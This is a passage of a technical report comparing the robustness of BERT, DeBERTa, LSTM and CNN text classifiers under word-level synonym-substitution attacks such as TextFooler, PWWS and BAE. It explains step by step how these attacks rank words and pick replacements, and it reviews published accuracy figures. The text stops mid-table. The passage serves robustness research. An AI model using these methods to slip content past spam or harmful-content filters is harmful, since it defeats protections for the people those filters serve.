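# Robustness of BERT and DeBERTa Compared with LSTM and CNN Text Classifiers under Word-Level Attacks

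## Text classifiers, word representations and measures of robustness

Text classification assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or legitimate for a message, or one of four sections for a news story. The usual tool is a neural network trained on labelled examples. Such networks have a well-documented weakness in that replacing a few words with near-synonyms can turn a correct label into a wrong one, even though a person should still give the new text the old label. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. The classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but when "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

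The victim model is the network that a word-level attack targets. BERT is a transformer, a type of network that has largely replaced two older designs, convolutional and recurrent classifiers. This report examines whether transformers also resist word-level attacks better than the older designs, and why. It compares base models, meaning classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training, which adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data, changes the comparison and needs separate treatment.

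Small fine-tuned classifiers still filter many posts and messages. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes machine-learning detectors as widely used against hate speech, misinformation and extremist posts, whose writers reword them to avoid detection. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness to rewording in phone apps, commercial spam filters and freely downloadable BERT-type spam models. Such models remain in use alongside chatbots partly because they perform well. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, May 2025) found that they often beat the large language models of the time on six difficult datasets.

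### One review, four models

All four models turn the words of the review into vectors (lists of numbers), combine those vectors, and use a final layer to convert the result into a probability for each label. They differ mostly in how they combine the vectors.

**WordCNN.** The convolutional classifier in most of these comparisons goes back to Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*. An embedding table supplies one vector for each whole word. A filter then slides along the sentence and computes one number for every window of *h* neighbouring words:

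c_i = f(w · x_{i:i+h−1} + b)

Here x_{i:i+h−1} stands for the vectors of the *h* words laid end to end, *w* for the filter's learned weights, *b* for a learned constant and *f* for a simple non-linear function. A three-word filter fits the review in three places ("perfect performance by", "performance by the", "by the actor"), so it produces three numbers. Max-pooling keeps only the largest. Kim used windows of 3, 4 and 5 words with 100 filters for each width, so a text of any length is represented by 300 numbers.

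A replaced word can only affect the windows that contain it. "Perfect" is the first word, so it falls into one window at each width. But if those windows supplied the maximum for many filters, most of the evidence for "positive" came from them, and replacing the word directly affects the output.

**WordLSTM**, the recurrent classifier, is a long short-term memory network. It uses the same kind of table but reads the words in order, updating a state vector after each one. Learned gates control how much of the old state it keeps. After the last word, "actor", the state reflects the whole review. Changing the first word, "perfect", changes every later state, but the effect has to last through four more updates to influence the final one. Many versions add a second pass from right to left, in which "perfect" comes last.

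*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses self-attention in place of the LSTM's recurrence and the CNN's convolution. Its subword tokenization has a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces and splits rarer words into several pieces ("spotless" might become "spot" and "less"). The model first represents each piece as the sum of a vector for the piece itself, one for its position, and one for which of two possible input sentences it belongs to.

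In each layer the network then computes a weight for every pair of pieces. If *H* is the matrix of current vectors, three learned matrices turn it into queries Q, keys K and values V, and the layer's output is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where *d* is the length of the vectors and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. The new vector for "performance" is thus a weighted mixture drawn from all the pieces in the review, those to its left and those to its right. Already after the first layer it contains something of "perfect". The smaller BERT, called BERT-base, stacks 12 such layers with vectors of 768 numbers. A special marker at the front of the text collects information in the same way, and its final vector goes to the label layer. For a two-label task that layer adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights to a network of 110 million.

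**DeBERTa.** BERT combines a word's content and position in one vector before the first layer. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps them separate, on the grounds that the relation between two words depends on their distance. For example, "deep" and "learning" are much more strongly related when they are adjacent. The attention score between two pieces is the sum of three terms, which match the first piece's content with the second's content, the first's content with their relative position, and their relative position with the second's content. In the review, the score between "perfect" and "performance" can therefore depend directly on their being adjacent. The model uses absolute position (first word, fifth word) only after the last layer, when it predicts hidden words during pretraining.

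He and colleagues also propose an adversarial fine-tuning method that perturbs the word vectors. They applied it only to a version with 1.5 billion parameters, so a smaller DeBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning still counts as a base model. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) describes a successor that keeps this attention mechanism but changes the pretraining task from predicting hidden words to detecting replaced ones.

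### What "pretrained" means for each

BERT is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a random 15% of the tokens, most of them masked, in unlabelled text comprising 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia. A network trained this way is called a masked language model. Fine-tuning then trains all its parameters on the labelled task.

WordCNN and WordLSTM are partly pretrained, although *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) calls them "non-pretrained". Both started from GloVe, a published table of word vectors derived from 6 billion words of text, while WordCNN's filters and WordLSTM's recurrent weights started from random numbers and learned only from the labelled examples. More of BERT's network is pretrained, but word2vec, a table similar to GloVe, was derived from about thirty times as much text as BERT, 100 billion words of Google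 News. Kim used word2vec in his WordCNN, which scored 76.1% on one set of film reviews with random starting vectors and 81.0% with the word2vec table.

Static word embeddings also hold more limited knowledge because they give each word a single vector, which is the same in "a perfect performance" and "a perfect mess". These vectors are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. Kim found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" in word2vec was "good". Fine-tuning the embeddings on film reviews changed the nearest neighbour to "terrible", but the vector was still the same in every sentence. In BERT and DeBERTa, only the input layer uses static vectors. From the first attention layer on, they produce contextual representations, in which the vector for "perfect" depends on the words around it.

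So a comparison between BERT and a WordLSTM involves several differences at once. The table below lists them and describes the older models as Jin and colleagues built them.

| | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT-base | DeBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How words combine | windows of 3 to 5 words, then max-pooling | state updated word by word, in both directions | self-attention | self-attention with separate relative positions |
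| Input units | whole words | whole words | subwords | subwords, different vocabulary |
| Pretrained part | embedding table | embedding table | all layers | all layers |
| Pretraining text | 6 billion words | 6 billion words | 3.3 billion words | 78 GB |
| Size | 300 filters | one layer, 150 hidden units | 12 layers, 110 million parameters | 12 layers of the same width |

With 200-dimensional word vectors, the WordCNN's filters have 240,000 weights. BERT-base has about 87 million, more than 300 times as many, even without the roughly 23 million in its token embedding table. If BERT withstands an attack better, the cause could be attention, pretraining, size or subword tokenization, and comparing the two models alone cannot separate their effects.

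Nor is BERT against DeBERTa a clean test of the attention mechanism. The two have the same number of layers and the same width, but DeBERTa's vocabulary is different and its pretraining text much larger, with web pages and stories on top of the books and Wikipedia. Even the name "WordLSTM" covers more than one model. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, who put all four architectures through the same attacks, used an LSTM that runs in one direction only and starts from 300-number word2vec vectors. They also dropped rare words from the vocabulary on the two larger of their four datasets. (Their tables attach "-base" to any model without adversarial training, which has nothing to do with the size called BERT-base.)

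### The recurring datasets

Most experiments use the same few public datasets. The lengths below are average word counts from Jin and colleagues, except those for SST-2 and TREC, which come from Chen and Ji.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | sentiment of single sentences from film reviews | 2 | 20 |
| SST-2 | sentiment of single sentences from film reviews | 2 | 19 |
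| IMDB | sentiment of whole film reviews | 2 | 215 |
| Yelp | sentiment of customer reviews | 2 | 152 |
| AG News | topic: world, sports, business, science/technology | 4 | 43 |
| TREC | what a question asks for (a person, a place, a number and so on) | 6 | 10 |

Text lengths depend on how a team prepares the data. Chen and Ji count an average of 268 words for an IMDB review and 32 for an AG News item. They also cut or pad IMDB reviews to 250 words and TREC questions to 15. Test sets can be small. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, and TREC has only 500 test questions, so each question changes accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

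### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a model labels correctly. After-attack accuracy is the share it still labels correctly once the attacker has tried to alter them. The attacker skips texts that the model already mislabels, and these count as errors in both figures.

The attack success rate leaves those texts out. Take a test set of N texts, of which the attacker skips S, succeeds on W and fails on F, so that N = S + W + F. Using the counts from which Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, define the two attack measures:

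clean accuracy = (W + F) / N

after-attack accuracy = F / N

attack success rate = W / (W + F) = 1 − (after-attack accuracy / clean accuracy)

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that the smaller denominator is meant to keep a model's ordinary mistakes from distorting the measure of its robustness.

The two attack measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Suppose model A labels 950 of 1,000 texts correctly and the attack overturns 855 of them. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 9.5%, and the success rate is 855/950, or 90%. Model B labels 800 correctly and loses 710, falling from 80% to 9%, with a success rate of 710/800, or 88.75%. Model A keeps more accuracy, yet the attack fools it more often when it has something to lose. Which figure matters depends on who is asking. The operator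 of a filter, facing an attacker who tries every message, wants to know how many it will still get right, and A is ahead. A spammer whose message was caught wants to know the chance that rewording will get it through, and by that standard A is the easier target. (On 1,000 texts the difference in after-attack accuracy comes to five texts, well within sampling error.)

Transformers usually have higher clean accuracy than older models, so any lead they have in after-attack accuracy may partly reflect better classification on clean text rather than greater robustness.

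Papers also define "success rate" differently. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses the term for clean accuracy minus after-attack accuracy. By that definition, model A scores 85.5 and model B scores 71, so a near-tie becomes a wide gap, almost entirely because A had higher clean accuracy. Jin and colleagues describe their success rate as wrong predictions divided by adversarial examples, but their printed figures fit the ratio above. Their WordLSTM's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 2.1% on Yelp, which gives the 97.8% they report.

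Measured robustness also depends on how the altered texts were produced. In most of the experiments, the attack is run separately against each model, usually as a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees the model's outputs but not its parameters. The attack can try one replacement after another and stop at the first error, which is why after-attack accuracy on a two-class task can fall far below the 50% expected from guessing. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, instead tested two detectors on a fixed set of 275 emails that other researchers had produced with several word- and character-level attacks. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, scored 99.04% on ordinary email and 63.64% on this set, while a simple word-counting model scored 98.59% and 64.00%. An attacker who adapted to each detector could well have pushed the accuracies lower.

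After-attack accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. It varies with the attack's search space, meaning the replacements it may consider, and its constraints, the tests of meaning and grammar that a changed text must pass. Morris and colleagues report an LSTM with 77.30% clean accuracy on SST-2 whose accuracy fell to 2.23% under one attack and 64.57% under another.

The perturbation rate is the percentage of a text's words that the attack replaced. If an attack fools two models on the same share of texts but has to change twice as many words for one of them, that model is more robust. The rate is only comparable within a dataset, since one changed word is 10% of a typical TREC question and less than half a percent of an IMDB review. It also has to be read alongside the success rate, because many attacks stop after a set number of replacements, and the hardest texts then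 count as failed attacks instead of showing high perturbation rates. For example, the 2021 contrastive-learning paper caps its own attack at 20 words, which doesn't restrict changes to a 10-word question but leaves about nine-tenths of an average IMDB review untouched.

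## How a synonym-substitution attack works

TextFooler is the attack that changed "perfect performance" to "spotless performance". Jin and colleagues published it in 2019 along with their comparison of WordCNN, WordLSTM and BERT. It is a black-box attack that uses the probability the victim model assigns to each label. Starting with a text that the model labels correctly, it finds the words that most affect the label, then replaces them one at a time until the label changes or there are no more words to replace.

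### TextFooler step by step

The attack deletes each word in turn and queries the victim again. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the victim gives the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the same text without the word w. The importance of w is then

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If deleting a word is enough to change the label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. With two classes, that rise equals the fall in the old label's probability, so the score doubles. TextFooler then sorts the words by score and discards stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

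TextFooler then collects up to 50 candidate replacements for the highest-scoring word from a table of word vectors. Each candidate's vector must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's vector, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The vectors are counter-fitted, which means researchers have adjusted them with lists of synonyms and antonyms so that opposites such as "good" and "bad" are no longer close together.

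Two filters remove some of the candidates. The first keeps only words with the same part of speech as the original. The second puts each candidate into the text and measures how similar the text is before and after the swap, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector. The published pseudocode compares each new version with the latest altered version rather than the original, so the text can drift a little further from the original with every swap.

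TextFooler queries the victim model once for each remaining candidate. If any candidates flip the label, the attack has succeeded, and TextFooler returns the one whose sentence is most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct label's probability, or the original word if no candidate lowers it, and moves to the next word on the list. The search is greedy because it never revisits an earlier choice.

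Take the sentence "A charming film with a clever ending", and suppose that a classifier labels it positive with probability 0.95. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) Deleting the four words that are not stop words gives these scores:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| clever | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| ending | 0.93 | 0.02 |
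| film | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "charming". Say the vectors supply "delightful", "lovely", "cute" and "charm". The part-of-speech filter removes "charm", which is a noun. The probability is 0.93 with "delightful", 0.90 with "lovely" and 0.62 with "cute". None of these is below 0.5, so TextFooler keeps "cute", which gives the lowest probability, and goes on to "clever". "Ingenious" gives 0.66, "smart" 0.58, "crafty" 0.41 and "cunning" 0.35. The last two flip the label. "Cunning" lowers the probability further, but if the encoder rates the sentence with "crafty" as closer to the original, the attack returns "A cute film with a crafty ending".

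The attack has changed two of the seven words, a perturbation rate of 29%, and used 15 queries: one for the original sentence, seven for the deletions and seven for the candidates. "A lovely film with a cunning ending" might also have fooled the classifier, but the attack never tested it because it had replaced "lovely" with "cute" before reaching "clever".

### Other sources of words, other searches

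Morris and colleagues divide an attack into four parts: a goal (here, any wrong label), a source of replacements, constraints that a changed text must satisfy, and a search method for choosing which of the permitted texts to try. Researchers can change one part without changing the others, and they sometimes keep the attack's name when they do. For example, the "TextFooler" in Morris and colleagues' toolkit accepts neighbours with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while the original paper requires at least 0.7, so the toolkit's version has more words to choose from.

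The attack needs a search method because the number of permitted texts is enormous. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that if each of W words has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. For a 20-word sentence with three replacements per word, that is about 1.1 trillion.

**PWWS** (probability weighted word saliency) is a greedy attack like TextFooler, with a different word list and a different ranking. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. They also let the attack swap a name for another of the same type, such as one place for another, choosing the most frequent name that does not occur in texts of the correct class. For each word i, the attack measures the saliency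 S_i, which is the fall in the correct label's probability when an "unknown word" marker takes the word's place, and ΔP_i, the fall when the most damaging synonym does. It ranks the words by

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

PWWS therefore ranks a word lower if it strongly affects the victim model's prediction but has no damaging synonym, whereas TextFooler would still try that word early. But PWWS has to test every synonym of every word before it makes its first replacement. In one of Yoo and colleagues' experiments on MR, successful attacks on BERT took an average of 205 queries with the PWWS ranking and 59 with TextFooler's deletion ranking.

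The **genetic attack** works on many versions of the text at once. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), it starts with 60 copies and replaces one randomly chosen word in each. It then picks pairs of versions, favouring those closest to fooling the victim model, and combines each pair into a new version by taking each word at random from one of the two. It replaces one more word in each new version and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. To find replacements for a word, the attack takes its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors and uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words.

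Particle swarm optimization also keeps a population of 60 versions of the text, but has no parents and offspring. In the attack from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019), each version (a "particle") copies words from its own best version so far and from the best version any particle has found, with a probability that changes over time. The attack also replaces words at random to explore new versions, and is less likely to do so the further a version is from the original text.

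This attack uses **sememes** to build its list of substitute words. A sememe is a minimal unit of meaning, and the HowNet database describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 of them. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. On SST-2, this gives an average of 11 substitutes per word, compared with about three from WordNet or the genetic attack's method. For "pie", WordNet has no synonyms, while HowNet gives about 60 substitutes, including "cheese" and "ham", so words with the same sememes are not always synonyms.

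**BAE** and **BERT-Attack**, both from 2020, get their candidates from a masked language model, so the candidates depend on the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the chosen word and takes the 50 words that BERT predicts as most probable in its place. A word can fit the sentence without having a similar meaning. For example, BERT may predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore needs filters much like TextFooler's. Some BAE variants insert words as well as replacing them.

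BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible while BERT proposes replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain in *BERT-ATTACK* that if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving the words visible also lets BERT produce candidates for every position in a single reading of the text. If BERT's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the attack combines candidates for the pieces and keeps the most fluent combinations.

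| Attack | Source of replacements | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | cosine similarity ≥ 0.7, part of speech, sentence similarity | greedy, words ranked by deletion |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms, names of the same type | none beyond the word list | greedy, saliency × effect of best synonym |
| Genetic | 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | distance limit, language model, at most 20% of words changed on IMDB | population of 60, up to 20 generations |
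| Sememe + particle swarm | HowNet words with matching sememes | part of speech, at most 25% of words changed | swarm of 60, up to 20 rounds |
| BAE (replacement only) | BERT's 50 best guesses for the hidden word | part of speech, sentence similarity ≥ 0.8 | greedy, words ranked by deletion |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's best guesses with the word visible | antonym filter for sentiment, sentence similarity, cap on share of words changed | greedy, words ranked by masking |

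Papers that propose a new search often also introduce a new word list or new constraints, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Yoo and colleagues criticise Jin and colleagues for comparing TextFooler with the genetic attack while running each under its own constraints. In their own experiments, Yoo and colleagues changed only the search while holding the space of permitted texts fixed, then did the reverse. The space of permitted texts affected the success rate more than the search did. With TextFooler's deletion ranking against BERT on Yelp, the success rate was 33.7% with counter-fitted neighbours, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet, all under strict similarity thresholds. Within the HowNet space, the success rate ranged from 72.3% for the weakest search to 96.6% for the strongest.

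Constraints can matter as much as the word list. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reports that tightening TextFooler's constraints cut its success rate by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset tested. Even applying the same constraint to all attacks can favour one of them. When *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) applied the same word-similarity threshold to four attacks, TextFooler performed much better than the other three, largely because it already draws its candidates from the vectors used to measure that similarity.

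### Random replacements do far less damage

Text classifiers lose fairly little accuracy when words are changed at random. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) replaced a random 10% of the words in AG News test items with arbitrary dictionary words, which did not have to be synonyms. The accuracy of an ordinary CNN fell by only 2.4 points. When they ran the synonym-substitution attack PWWS on 200 items that a CNN had labelled correctly, the CNN still labelled 37.5% of them correctly. The two tests may have changed different shares of the words (PWWS replaced about 17% on AG News in Ren and colleagues' own experiment), but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap, given that PWWS used synonyms.

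Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's word ranking against a control that replaced the same share of words but picked them at random. Both used TextFooler's method of choosing replacements. On MR, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3% with random words and to 11.5% with ranked words. On AG News, it fell from 94.2% to 80.8% with random words and to 12.5% with ranked words. At these rates, the attack changes three or four words in a typical MR sentence, and random selection often picks words that have little to do with the label.

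This control is only half random, though, because the attack still queries the victim to find the most damaging replacement for each word. Ren and colleagues separated the two decisions, using WordNet synonyms throughout:

| Attack on WordCNN, IMDB | Accuracy | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86.55% | – |
| random synonyms | 45.36% | 22.01% |
| most damaging synonym, words in reading order | 10.00% | 15.06% |
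| most damaging synonym, words in PWWS order | 5.50% | 3.81% |

Choosing synonyms well rather than at random adds 35 points of damage, while choosing a good order in which to replace the words adds less than five. The better order mainly reduces the share of words that has to change, from 15% to under 4%. Even the random attack does considerable damage here, partly because it keeps replacing words until the label changes. This gives it many chances to cause an error, while Wang and colleagues' random test had one chance per text.

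Yoo and colleagues' results fit this reading. They didn't limit the number of changed words, so an attack in random order could eventually reach every word that mattered. With WordNet synonyms against BERT on MR, random order succeeded on 53.4% of texts and deletion ranking on 54.0%. The order did matter on Yelp with HowNet, where the figures were 72.3% and 91.9%. Li and colleagues had BERT-Attack start with the *least* important words. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, this order still cut BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 27.2%, changing 15.0% of the words. The normal order cut accuracy to 7.9% and changed 8.8% of the words.

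Jin and colleagues' 68.3% therefore shows what happens when an attack chooses its target words poorly and can change only a few of them. It doesn't show that ranking is indispensable. Across all these controls, the damage grows as the attack makes more use of the victim model's outputs, whether to pick the word, pick the replacement or decide when to stop. Results for the genetic attack fit this pattern. Alzantot and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that keeps applying the best available replacement to randomly chosen words. Against an LSTM on IMDB, with the same candidates and the same 20% cap, the simpler version succeeded on 52% of reviews and the full search on 97%.

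### Each victim faces different texts

The attack relies on the victim's outputs throughout, so it usually produces different altered versions of the same text for different victims. Suppose a second classifier's prediction for "A charming film with a clever ending" depends mostly on "clever". TextFooler would try replacing that word first, and if "cunning" flipped the label, it would stop with "A charming film with a cunning ending". The first classifier is never tested on that sentence and might well label it correctly.

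Texts that fool one model often do fail against another. Jin and colleagues collected altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one of their three models and gave them to the other two:

| Reviews that fooled | WordCNN's accuracy | WordLSTM's accuracy | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | – | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| WordLSTM | 74.9% | – | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | – |

BERT's 90.2% is almost the same as its clean accuracy of 90.9%, so the reviews that fooled WordCNN were hardly any harder for BERT than unaltered ones. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on AG News when they ran PWWS against a one-directional LSTM. That LSTM classified 30.0% of the resulting texts correctly, compared with 67.5% for a bidirectional LSTM and 93.0% for BERT, which suggests that similar architectures share more weaknesses.

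Adversarial examples are less specific to the model they were built to fool when the texts are short and the attack has many substitutes to choose from. On SST-2, BERT correctly labelled only 64.7% of the sentences that had fooled a bidirectional LSTM in Zang and colleagues' particle swarm attack, and the LSTM correctly labelled 58.1% of those that had fooled BERT. Some of these sentences may be hard for any classifier because the replacement changed the sentiment.

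Jin and colleagues run the attack separately against each model, so the accuracies they report on MR, 11.5% for BERT and 3.1% for WordLSTM, come from two different sets of altered texts. Testing every model on the same altered texts would be biased against the model the attacker used to write them. On the reviews that fooled WordCNN, for example, WordCNN scores zero by construction and BERT scores 90.2%, which greatly exaggerates the difference between them. Attacking each model separately is fairer, but the amount of effort the attack spends can differ between models.

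### What a query budget would change

TextFooler stops when it succeeds or has no words left to try, so it makes more queries to a model that is harder to fool. On IMDB, Jin and colleagues counted an average of 524 queries per review against WordCNN, 666 against WordLSTM and 1,134 against BERT. For each model, about 215 of these queries rank the words, one for every word in an average review. The rest test replacements, and BERT required about three times as many of those as WordCNN.

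With a limit of, say, 600 queries per review, many of the attacks that succeeded against BERT would probably have failed, but fewer of those against WordCNN would have. BERT's lead in after-attack accuracy would then have been larger. It is hard to estimate the difference from average query counts because they also include failed attacks that went through the whole list of words, and BERT had more of those.

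Yoo and colleagues' query averages cover only successful attacks, and the effect of a query limit depends on the setting. On Yelp, the attack with counter-fitted neighbours and deletion ranking needed an average of 189 queries for BERT and 181 for an LSTM, so a limit would have affected the two about equally. The attack with HowNet words and the particle swarm had similar success rates, 96.6% against BERT and 98.8% against the LSTM, but it needed an average of 62,346 queries for BERT and 34,659 for the LSTM. A limit between those two averages would have made BERT look clearly more robust.

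Allowing more queries can also narrow the gap between models. On MR with substitutes from HowNet, deletion ranking fooled BERT on 53.6% of texts and the LSTM on 80.2%, a difference of almost 27 points. The swarm search used the same substitutes and reached 82.4% and 89.0%, a difference of less than seven points, but its successful attacks on BERT took 2,039 queries on average instead of 59. In this experiment, most of BERT's advantage under deletion ranking came from texts that a longer search could break.

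The choice of attack also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Deletion ranking uses one query per word before it tries any replacement, so Yoo and colleagues found random order more successful when very few queries were allowed. With more queries, deletion ranking did better than random order, and on Yelp and MR, slower searches that reconsider every position after each swap eventually did better than both. BERT-Attack used 454 queries per IMDB review against BERT, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler, and left BERT with slightly lower accuracy (11.4% against 13.6%). A spammer who has to send a message to learn whether it gets through can make far fewer attempts than any of these attacks, and usually sees only whether the filter blocked it, not the probabilities that all six attacks use to choose their next word.

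## BERT against LSTMs and CNNs in the first comparisons

When Jin and colleagues published TextFooler in 2019, they knew of almost no earlier attack on a BERT text classifier. They used TextFooler to attack a WordCNN, a WordLSTM and BERT-base on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each of five datasets: MR, IMDB, Yelp, AG News and Fake News. The Fake News articles average 885 words, and the classifier has to tell fabricated ones from real ones.

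### BERT keeps more accuracy under TextFooler

Each cell gives the clean accuracy, then the after-attack accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 |
| IMDB | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| Yelp | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 |
| AG News | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |
| Fake News | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 |

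BERT did better than WordCNN and WordLSTM on all five datasets, but it still misclassified at least four texts in five after the TextFooler attack. On MR, the attack's success rate was 96.4% against WordCNN, 96.2% against WordLSTM and 86.6% against BERT. On IMDB, the rates were 100%, 99.7% and 85.0%, respectively. BERT therefore withstood about one attack in seven on these two datasets, while the older models withstood almost none.

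Very little of BERT's lead in after-attack accuracy comes directly from its higher clean accuracy. If TextFooler had fooled BERT on MR at the same rate as it fooled WordLSTM, BERT's after-attack accuracy would have been 3.3% instead of 11.5%.

TextFooler also had to work harder against BERT. The figures are in the order WordCNN / WordLSTM / BERT:

| Dataset | Words replaced (%) | Queries per text |
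|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.3 / 14.9 / 16.7 | 123 / 126 / 166 |
| IMDB | 3.5 / 5.1 / 6.1 | 524 / 666 / 1,134 |
| Yelp | 8.3 / 10.6 / 13.9 | 487 / 629 / 827 |
| AG News | 15.2 / 18.6 / 22.0 | 228 / 273 / 357 |
| Fake News | 11.0 / 10.1 / 11.7 | 3,367 / 3,343 / 4,403 |

Fooling BERT on an average IMDB review took about 13 replaced words, compared with seven or eight for WordCNN. The texts altered to fool BERT were also less similar to the originals. On AG News, the average similarity measured by a sentence encoder was 0.76 for WordCNN, 0.63 for WordLSTM and 0.57 for BERT.

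The Fake News dataset gives the weakest evidence that BERT is more robust. BERT leads WordLSTM by 2.9 points, which could be chance in samples of 1,000, and all three models did much better on this dataset than on the others. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make real articles look fake to the classifiers but had much more trouble making fake articles look real. The articles still classified correctly after the attack were therefore probably mostly fake, whichever model was attacked.

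### No lead on sentence pairs

Jin and colleagues also attacked models for textual entailment, which decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For this task, they replaced WordCNN and WordLSTM with two LSTM-based models, InferSent and ESIM.

| Dataset | InferSent | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.3 → 3.5 | 86.5 → 5.1 | 89.4 → 4.0 |
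| MultiNLI (matched) | 70.9 → 6.7 | 77.6 → 7.7 | 85.1 → 9.6 |

On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, BERT has no advantage. On MultiNLI, which has more varied and complex sentences, BERT has the highest accuracy after the attack, largely because it had the highest accuracy before it. The attack's success rate is 88.7% against BERT, close to the 90.6% and 90.1% against the other two models.

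Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found a clearer reversal. They compared BERT with a bidirectional LSTM under three attacks: TextFooler, the particle swarm, and a search of their own that carries several partly altered versions forward at each step. Every attack got the same list of at most five replacements per word and could change at most 25% of the words, so only the search differed. On 200 random texts per dataset, they also tested every permitted replacement of one word, then of two words, which shows whether a successful change exists at all. The table gives the percentage of texts fooled, for the LSTM and then BERT:

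| Method | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 55.0 / 33.8 | 85.4 / 71.4 | 59.2 / 63.6 |
| Particle swarm | 72.3 / 60.7 | 94.7 / 87.1 | 50.5 / 58.7 |
| Yang and colleagues' search | 74.4 / 65.0 | 98.9 / 89.9 | 76.4 / 84.5 |
| Every one-word change | 36.0 / 20.0 | 15.6 / 12.7 | 56.9 / 71.4 |
| Every change of up to two words | 58.0 / 40.0 | 32.0 / 25.9 | 76.9 / 88.0 |

By every method, BERT is harder to fool on both sets of film reviews but easier to fool on SNLI. The last two rows don't depend on a search, so the SNLI result can't be due to how the attacks look for replacements. Replacing a single word was enough to make BERT misclassify 71% of the SNLI texts.

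The task may be part of the reason. The attacks on SNLI changed only the second sentence, which has about eight words, and one word often decides the answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running" becoming "a girl is running", which no longer follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat. A more accurate model would be right to change its answer, but the attack would count the change as a success. Neither study measured how often this happened with BERT and with the LSTMs.

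The reversal also applies only to the worst case. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random combinations of replacements for each text and measured how many the model still labelled correctly. BERT did better than the LSTM on all three datasets, including SNLI. On MR, it labelled more than nine-tenths of the combinations correctly for 91.0% of the sentences, compared with 79.2% for the LSTM. So on SNLI, a harmful combination is more likely to exist for BERT than for the LSTM, but choosing synonyms at random is less likely to find one.

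### BAE's seven datasets

Garg and Ramakrishnan ran both TextFooler and their own attack, BAE, against a WordCNN, a WordLSTM and BERT-base in 2020. They concluded that BERT is more robust to both attacks, possibly because of its size and pretraining. Their results support this for BAE much better than for TextFooler. All figures are accuracies in the order WordCNN / WordLSTM / BERT, and the BAE column is for the version that only replaces words:

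| Dataset (test texts) | Clean | After TextFooler | After BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (100) | 82 / 88 / 96 | 42 / 31 / 30 | 16 / 21 / 36 |
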